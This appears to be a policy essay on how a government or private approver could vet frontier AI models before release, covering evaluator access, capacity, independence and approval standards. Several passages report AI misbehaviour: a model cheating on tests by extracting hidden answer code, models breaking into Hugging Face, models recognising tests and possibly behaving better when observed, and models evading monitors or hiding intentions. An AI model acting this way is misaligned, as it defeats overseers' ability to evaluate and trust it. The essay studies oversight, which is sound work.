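Many developers don't disclose the time they allow, so these cases may not be typical. Given a short deadline, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. An approver in that position would have to delay the release or approve a model it had not properly examined.

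Testers also narrow their questions to fit the time and access they have. METR (2026) gave Opus 5.5 five tasks to assess whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. METR did not try to verify that the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to judge its alignment, meaning whether it reliably pursues the goals its developer intends. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that findings from external testing were "consistent with" its own conclusion about the model's research abilities. Even if accurate, that statement could reassure readers more than METR's work justifies.

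OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), it received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its write-up. METR reported that this review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could still legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warned the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. A law could remove the developer's power to block conclusions by letting an approver publish its verdict without the developer's consent.

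### The version tested and the version released

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. METR (2026) published its observations that day, but they dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. A developer can train a model a lot further in seven weeks. That training may make the model safer, but an outsider who has seen only the early snapshot can't confirm that.

Safeguards can change even faster than the model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, describes a set of safeguards that limited Fable 5's usefulness for building other frontier language models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At launch, users couldn't see when they were active. After complaints, Anthropic announced that it would visibly redirect the affected requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who measured Fable's skill at AI research in its first days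 could have tested a deliberately weakened model without realizing it.

Developers also make honest mistakes about what they tested. Anthropic corrected the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 25 June 2026, 16 days after the models came out. The card had described a change to one benchmark's grading that wasn't yet in place when the company produced the published scores. The mistake was minor and Anthropic fixed it openly, but an outsider would have needed the company's internal records to find it.

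This is the easiest of the four problems to solve. An approver could record a digital fingerprint of the weights it examined, list the filters and settings, and check both against the product on launch day. It should also test more than one version. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get. Tests like these can show what the underlying model might do if the safeguards failed, but the approver would need to test the finished product separately to learn how likely the safeguards are to fail.

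### What nobody knows

An approver with every document and unlimited access would still face questions that the developer can't answer either. Some models are now too capable for the available tests to measure their limits. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. METR judged from other evidence that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

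METR often expresses its results as a time horizon, the amount of human working time needed for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a threshold were set at 24 hours, an approver couldn't tell from that result whether the model exceeded it.

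GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusted none of these figures. Even with good access, it had to rely partly on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

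Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better under observation, a good test result may not show how it will behave in ordinary use. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this. The model mentioned it less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic didn't take this as proof that it was less aware. METR likewise saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment.

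According to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic studied this awareness by looking for signs of it inside the model and trying to suppress them. An approver that could only send queries couldn't repeat those experiments. The most dangerous models may also be the best at recognizing tests. If so, the test in the worked example would catch fewer than 80% of dangerous models, and nobody would know how many fewer.

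GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR. OpenAI had detected and reported it, so METR thought the company would probably catch worse tendencies too. But by the same reasoning, a future model that misbehaved much less could be either safer or better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR thinks outsiders can't tell which from a conventional test before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

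A disclosure law can't make a developer reveal what it hasn't discovered. An approver knows no less than the developer about these questions, and it has the advantage of not earning money from the release. It could refuse to approve a model until researchers learn more, but it couldn't honestly certify that the danger is absent.

### What only the staff can tell an outsider

Outsiders can learn a lot from private documents. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, it found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence about risk. METR could find those flaws by reading closely, but for its 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, it also had to ask Anthropic for more evidence, which it received in writing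 and in conversation. METR later acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

Conversations like these depend on employees feeling free to talk. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed account in late August. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

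The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had blamed how he communicated with METR but gave no details, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and according to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the firings would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

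OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while telling an investigator something important. But even if the dismissals were justified, OpenAI's remaining staff now have a strong reason to say less to outsiders unless they know exactly what they're allowed to say. An approver could therefore lose a valuable source even if the company gives it every document it requests.

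Whistleblower protection would help, and California's SB 53 already requires some, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). But it mainly helps people who have a serious danger or violation to report, and much of what an approver needs to know is more ordinary. An engineer may remember that a biology test got only an afternoon because the launch was close. That breaks no law and may not seem worth reporting. A better rule would let staff answer any question from the approver despite any confidentiality agreement, and forbid the company from punishing them for answering. In return, the approver would need strict secrecy rules.

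Evaluators inside the company, as in the draft SAFE AI Act, would be more likely to hear about that rushed afternoon. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of what longer access can achieve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on it, studied internal performance, computing and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That is much better evidence than ten days of queries could provide, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

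Congress could give government evaluators that access by law. The evaluators should also be able to choose whom they interview and attend tests without an invitation, because a developer that controls interviews and invitations could keep them away from the people who know most.

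## Who would judge: expertise, capacity and independence

Even evaluators who can interview anyone at a developer need the expertise to ask the right questions. The US government's main source of that expertise is CAISI, which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026. It gets $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its British counterpart has about eight times as much funding.

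### CAISI and the UK institute

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million | £66 million |
| Technical staff | About 28, if it spent all its funding on them | More than 100 |
| Pay for technical staff | Up to about $195,000 on the normal federal scale | £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers |
| Head | Acting since July 2026 | Interim |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

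The AI Security Institute publishes the British funding and staffing figures, and the pay range comes from one of its job advertisements, *Expression of Interest*. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. The American staffing figure is a rough calculation based on an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, that each technical employee would cost CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overheads.

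IFP puts CAISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, including a loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a bare version of the work the administration has assigned it, and $84 million to do all of it. That work includes testing models, writing standards and briefing officials, but not approving releases, which would also require lawyers and people to handle appeals.

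CAISI may get more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by officials at its parent agency, sets out a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting the agency's laboratory programmes by about $115 million. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

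Pay is an obstacle to hiring, since developers can offer senior researchers several times the top federal salary. IFP thinks CAISI would have to use special hiring powers to pay its team leads above the normal ceiling. But the British institute's top advertised salary is worth about the same as that ceiling, and nearly half of it is a technical allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. The institute has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, including leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Low pay alone doesn't explain why CAISI is so small.

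Experts disagree about how much computing power an approver needs. The Institute for Security and Technology considers it a smaller problem than pay, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. IFP's budget reflects a similar view, allotting a little under $6 million of the $84 million to computing. But MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's warning in July that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". This warning deserves more weight, because it comes from people who run these tests. The British institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. CAISI has nothing similar in its budget, and if it relied on the computing power that Anthropic has offered government testers,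 it would depend on a company it was judging.

Developers rarely say how many people work on safety. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. That count is old and leaves out many people who test models or build filters, so it can't show who has the larger team now. It does suggest that a government body with 100 good researchers wouldn't necessarily be outnumbered on a particular question. But developers would vastly outspend it. To fall into the top tier of the July FRONTIER bill, a company needed $10 billion of AI spending over three years. That averages about $3.3 billion a year, more than 300 times CAISI's yearly appropriation.

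### How capacity limits a gate

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a framework that would let a model go on sale if CAISI misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized the framework for this. How often CAISI would miss the deadline depends on how many reviewers it has.

Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year, and a proper review takes ten specialists six weeks. The 20 reviews would take 1,200 weeks of work. If each person works 45 weeks a year, the agency would need about 27 reviewers, and employing them would use up nearly all of CAISI's $10 million. With half as many reviewers, ten of the models would go on sale without a full review.

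Without the deadline, the developers of those ten models would have to wait. The agency could also spend three weeks on each model instead of six. An overworked agency would probably find this the most tempting choice, because every model would still get a certificate.

The estimate of 27 people covers the reviews but not the development of new tests. IFP expects CAISI to spend $24.6 million a year on developing evaluations and standards, compared with $13.7 million on running evaluations and monitoring the field. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that OpenAI's plan would have the same few experts at CAISI build several new functions at once, such as certifying outside assessors and measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development.

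### Experts inside government

A government approver has some advantages that a private one can't easily buy. It doesn't need the developer to hire it again, and it can use classified intelligence about hostile states and draw on government specialists in biological and nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology warns, though, that CAISI would still need clearances and formal arrangements to get that information from other agencies.

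The greater problem in Washington is political independence. In April 2026 the administration hired a CAISI director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his replacement, Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the head of the parent agency took over as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers.

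Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought the move could bring CAISI more influence and money. They may be right, but a tester that reports to the president's staff would find it hard to contradict a president who has told AI companies to police themselves.

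Congress could once protect a regulator by barring the president from firing its leaders without a good reason. The Supreme Court largely ended that option in June 2026. A law could still require the approver to publish its findings and explain in writing why it approved or refused a model. That wouldn't stop a president from replacing the director, but overruling the staff quietly would be harder.

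### Private verifiers

Supporters of independent verification organizations think private firms can hire faster than governments and change their methods as models change. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that such verifiers can adapt in ways fixed rules can't. Lori Trahan's office quotes both in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements for the July FRONTIER bill.

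The Institute for Security and Technology says that a pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today". Governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many products to check themselves, and the institute doubts that this reason applies when there are only about five AI developers. It also worries about companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested that worry. Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tried a different system on about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a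 central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

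The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show precisely how much each change mattered. But it is strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay its own judge. A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, isn't enough, because a developer that dislikes the result can hire someone else next time. The temptation to please clients may be greater in AI than it was in Gujarat, since an auditor with only five possible clients depends heavily on each one.

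Congress could copy much of the Gujarat system by taxing developers to pay for a central fund and letting the regulator assign the verifiers. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. Engineers can put another probe in a chimney and compare the readings, whereas AI testers don't agree on how to measure some of the worst risks. A second team could still rerun a random sample of tests on the same version of a model. If it found the model capable of much more than the first team had found, the regulator would have good reason to question the first team's work.

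### The developer's own engineers

Aviation regulators have long dealt with a shortage of experts by delegating work to manufacturers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees check on its behalf that parts of an aircraft meet federal standards. These employees know the design well, and Boeing pays them. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

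Elwell was testifying after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House transportation committee, explains how the FAA missed the danger.

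Boeing had evidence of the problem in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

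Airlines had become very safe while regulators delegated much of their work, so the Boeing case doesn't prove that delegation always fails. An FAA with no help from manufacturers might also have made mistakes. But the regulator needs enough experts to notice when the manufacturer's account is wrong. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 employees with delegated powers. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which employees manufacturers could appoint to use these powers, and made it illegal to put undue pressure on those employees.

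Delegation would be riskier in AI. Boeing's engineers were checking designs against detailed federal standards, which don't exist for frontier models. An OpenAI employee acting for CAISI would have to make many more judgments, and might fear being fired, as three of the company's researchers were in October. Delegation could still work for routine tasks, such as confirming that a developer has released the version CAISI examined, if CAISI checked some of the results itself.

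Anthropic also takes aviation as a model. In June 2026 it proposed an FAA-style testing regime that would let the government block or reverse releases that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The FAA is a good model for that power, as long as the government doesn't depend on AI developers the way the FAA depends on aircraft manufacturers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or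 evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). An auditor who starts on time may therefore have to wait a month for the company to settle the standard, its own, that the auditor will check it against.

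The accord's main terms look weak beside both of the systems in the Gujarat experiment.

| | Gujarat's usual system | Gujarat's experimental system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Presumably the company |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Rarely anyone | Engineers who repeat some measurements | Nobody specified |
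| Who receives the findings | The state regulator | The state regulator | A committee of the company's board |

Even the unreliable Gujarat auditors had to report to a regulator. The commitments that the White House and reporters have described don't require AI auditors to tell the government or the public what they find. They also don't specify which models, records or staff an auditor may see. A company could meet the commitments by showing its auditor written procedures and very little of the underlying testing.

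A bad finding would go to the board committee, which could press executives to act, but it wouldn't automatically delay a release. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called them "morally binding" and said he would appoint about ten people to watch over the whole enterprise. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote him in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* as saying the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals may well report each other's failures, but they also share an interest in keeping the industry's rules light.

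Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and its text says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Boards can also be useful, because directors who receive a written warning will find it hard to claim later that they knew nothing. Listed companies use a similar arrangement for their accounts, but they must publish the auditor's opinion, and in the United States a separate body inspects the auditing firms. The accord lacks both protections, so outsiders have little reason to trust the advice it gives directors.

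Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is good. The July FRONTIER text at least required verifiers to get a licence, which they could lose.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to end up serving the companies it oversees. It can happen without bribery, for example if an official hopes to work for one of those companies later or, after years of talking mostly to their engineers, comes to see problems the way they do.

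People in AI policy change employers often. The author notes to *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's frontier AI law by Ziosi and others, show that one contributor has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services. The senior staff of Britain's institute have moved from developers to government. These moves show how few people understand the subject well enough to write the rules, carry them out or comply with them. They are not evidence of wrongdoing.

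The Institute for Security and Technology considers the movement of staff between AI developers and government close to unavoidable, because frontier developers are almost the only places where people learn to evaluate frontier models. It recommends that officials stay out of cases involving former employers and wait before taking jobs in the industry. Some of the best candidates will refuse a government salary if they then can't work for any leading developer for a year. The government could partly offset this by paying people during the waiting period, which would be cheap for a staff of 100.

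Companies can also influence a regulator through its tests. OpenAI proposed that CAISI work with developers on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, using data the developers supply. Suppose the law then required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on the test. If the companies had suggested mostly tasks their models did poorly on, a dangerous model might score 40% and avoid the safeguards without anyone breaking a rule. The institute warns that a neutral law built on benchmarks the industry wrote would be "in effect, an industry regime".

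CAISI can't simply exclude the companies, because they have much of the knowledge it needs. It could publish its methods where that is safe, ask independent researchers to check them, and keep the final decision about what goes into a test.

Government money doesn't remove every conflict of interest either. Britain is setting up a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is to detect and track biological threats, not to approve models, so the gift seems reasonable. It would be much harder to defend if the lab decided whether those companies could release their models.

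### Whether a small body would be enough

The strongest reply to doubts about capacity is that an AI approver would have only about five developers to review. The 60,000 bank examiners that Carpenter and Ezell mention oversee thousands of banks, many with branches, borrowers and local managers to check. At IFP's cost per person, 100 technical staff would cost about $35 million a year, which is several times what CAISI gets now but very little for a national regulator.

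The approver would deal with few companies, but each has several models, and each model comes in versions with different safeguards. If the law also covered internal use, as the SAFE draft does, the approver would have to examine models that are never sold. It would need separate experts in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and the behaviour of AI agents, and couldn't easily move a virologist to a cyber review to clear a backlog. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government reviewers could do most of the work at first, with private assessors helping if the number of models grows.

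Losing a few people can also damage a small approver. If only two of its staff were qualified to judge a biology evaluation, a developer could legally hire both. Moving three senior officials to the White House might barely affect a bank regulator but could seriously weaken CAISI. Congress would therefore have to pay for more experts than the approver needed in an ordinary month, which legislators tend to regard as waste.

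Britain has shown that a government can hire a competent staff of about the right size. But its institute has never had to refuse a release, so nobody knows how well it would withstand pressure from a developer with billions of dollars at stake, or from a minister who wanted that developer to build its next data centre in Britain.

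## What standard an approver would apply

If Britain's AI Security Institute gained the power to refuse a release, its staff would need to know what counts as safe enough. An approver's verdict can replace a developer's only if competent people with the same evidence would usually agree on it. Lawmakers and developers have suggested several kinds of standard that might produce such agreement.

| Standard | Example | What it settles | What someone still has to judge |
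|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | No release above a set score on a named test | Every case, once the score is known | Whether the score still reflects the danger |
| Threshold of harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Which disasters count | How likely they are |
| Balance | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | What to do once both sides have numbers | The numbers |
| Safety case | A structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use | What the developer must support with evidence | Whether the argument is convincing |

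### Scores and other precise rules

A clerk could apply a precise rule, but somebody has to choose the test, and models outgrow tests quickly. In 2020 the best language model scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. No model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. If a 2020 law had required approval for any model scoring above 60%, it would now cover every serious model without helping the approver tell which ones were dangerous.

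Some tests measure the danger more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model, and measuring how much more often they succeed with it. Someone still has to decide how large an increase is too much. For example, if the success rate rose from 2% to 6%, it would triple but go up by only four percentage points.

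Computing power once looked like a better basis for rules. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that governments could track which companies were using a lot of it, and that the amount roughly predicted what a new model would be able to do. The July text of the FRONTIER Act took this approach, covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But in December, Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If Anthropic's figure includes every stage of training, the July text would not have treated those models as frontier models.

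### The dispute over perplexity

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about another number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. They were discussing limits on development rather than release, but an approver would face the same problems with any single score.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a passage has *N* tokens, and the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of *pᵢ* at each point, then

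log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *pᵢ*.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a log-perplexity of about 1.39, and better predictors have lower values. Developers also call this number "loss", and they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good answers.

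OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using log-perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's piece.

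Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

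Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

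| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Such a limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, Kaplan also warned that a developer could cheat by making its loss look worse, at almost no cost and without weakening the model.

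Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a milder version. Suppose a developer chooses tokens that make up one in a thousand of the test's tokens, and trains its model to give them a probability of one in a billion instead of one in two. The model would still write almost as well as before, but its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.02. OpenAI's models took about 11 months to improve by that much, at the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for 2022 to early 2026 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

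Even honest developers can't compare their loss figures directly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token and the one that splits it into 1,200 has 0.75. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference.

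Deliberate gaming is harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch many tricks by reading the training code and data and trying to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. But a developer might have good reasons to change how its model splits text, or to train it to predict several tokens at once. The auditor would have to decide whether such a change was cheating, so the precise rule would again depend on someone's judgment.

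Larsen and colleagues still support a limit because it would slow progress and developers could improve the limit over time. It would probably slow progress only partly, because Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. This may not hold for closed models.

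Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to game all of these at once. But an approver would have to decide what to do about a model that was only moderately capable and very good at evading monitors.

### Thresholds of harm

Legislators have mostly defined the disaster they want to prevent and left the choice of tests to others. The July text of the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given non-public help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded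 control. Anthropic's draft bill uses almost the same figures, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

A definition like this settles some arguments in advance. For example, a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The limit to a single incident could matter more. If criminals used a model to extort $2 million from each of 1,000 hospitals, the total would be $2 billion, but the attacks might count as a catastrophe only if a court treated them as one incident.

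The threshold also doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. Almost any frontier model could contribute to 51 deaths through some chain of events. The words "foreseeable and material" exclude far-fetched scenarios, but an approver would still have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance was material.

### Weighing benefits against risks

The July text brought in probability through its balance, under which a model's expected benefits had to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose that releasing a model would bring $2 billion of benefit and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If *p* is the chance that the release leads to a catastrophe, the model passes only if

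*p* × $1 trillion < $2 billion, so *p* < 0.2%.

Two assessors can read the same virology scores and chemists' comments, apply the standard correctly, and reach opposite decisions. One who puts the chance at 0.05% expects $500 million of harm and approves the release, while one who puts it at 1% expects $10 billion and refuses.

It would take a very long time to learn from experience which assessor was right. Suppose developers release 20 such models in a year and no catastrophe follows. The first assessor would have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second about 82%. Someone who had thought them equally credible would now favour the first by only 55 to 45. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of catastrophe was below 0.2% per release, the approver would need about 1,500 releases without one. At that rate this would take 75 years, and the early models would reveal little about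 the later ones.

Averaging the estimates doesn't avoid the problem. The average of these two is 0.525%, so the approver would refuse. Even if four assessors said 0.05% and only one said 1%, the average would be 0.24%, which is still too high. Whoever chooses the assessors could therefore determine whether the release is approved.

The benefits are uncertain too. If the developer persuades the approver that the release is worth $20 billion, the limit rises to 2% and both assessors approve. An approver that used this standard would need economists as well as virologists, and it should be wary of a developer's sales forecasts.

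### Safety cases

An approver could instead ask the developer for a safety case. The developer might claim that releasing a model to paying customers won't give anyone serious help with a mass-casualty attack. It would divide this claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each, for instance that the filters block nearly all dangerous requests and that staff would ban a persistent attacker in time.

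An approver can reject a safety case without estimating the chance of disaster, because it only has to find a necessary step that lacks support. METR did something similar when it found that Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey in a risk report. The developer can answer criticism this specific, so a safety case is a good way to organize a disagreement.

Accepting a safety case requires more judgment. If a case needs five separate claims to be true, and the approver is 95% sure of each, it is only about 77% sure of all five. A false claim wouldn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, but the approver would have to decide how much the remaining doubt mattered. It would also have to consider dangers the developer had left out, perhaps because nobody had thought of them.

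Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a "viable safety case" easier to game than a perplexity limit, because it involves no concrete measurement. They are probably right if the developer decides what is viable. An outside approver could make gaming harder by paying a second team to look for flaws in the case. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to test safety cases this way before anyone uses the models those cases describe.

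### When nobody can defend a probability

For some dangers, an honest expert might refuse to give even a rough estimate. For example, nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a model is hiding harmful intentions from its testers. Any number between one in a million and one in ten might be defensible, and an approver could weigh the risks against the benefits only after somebody had picked a number.

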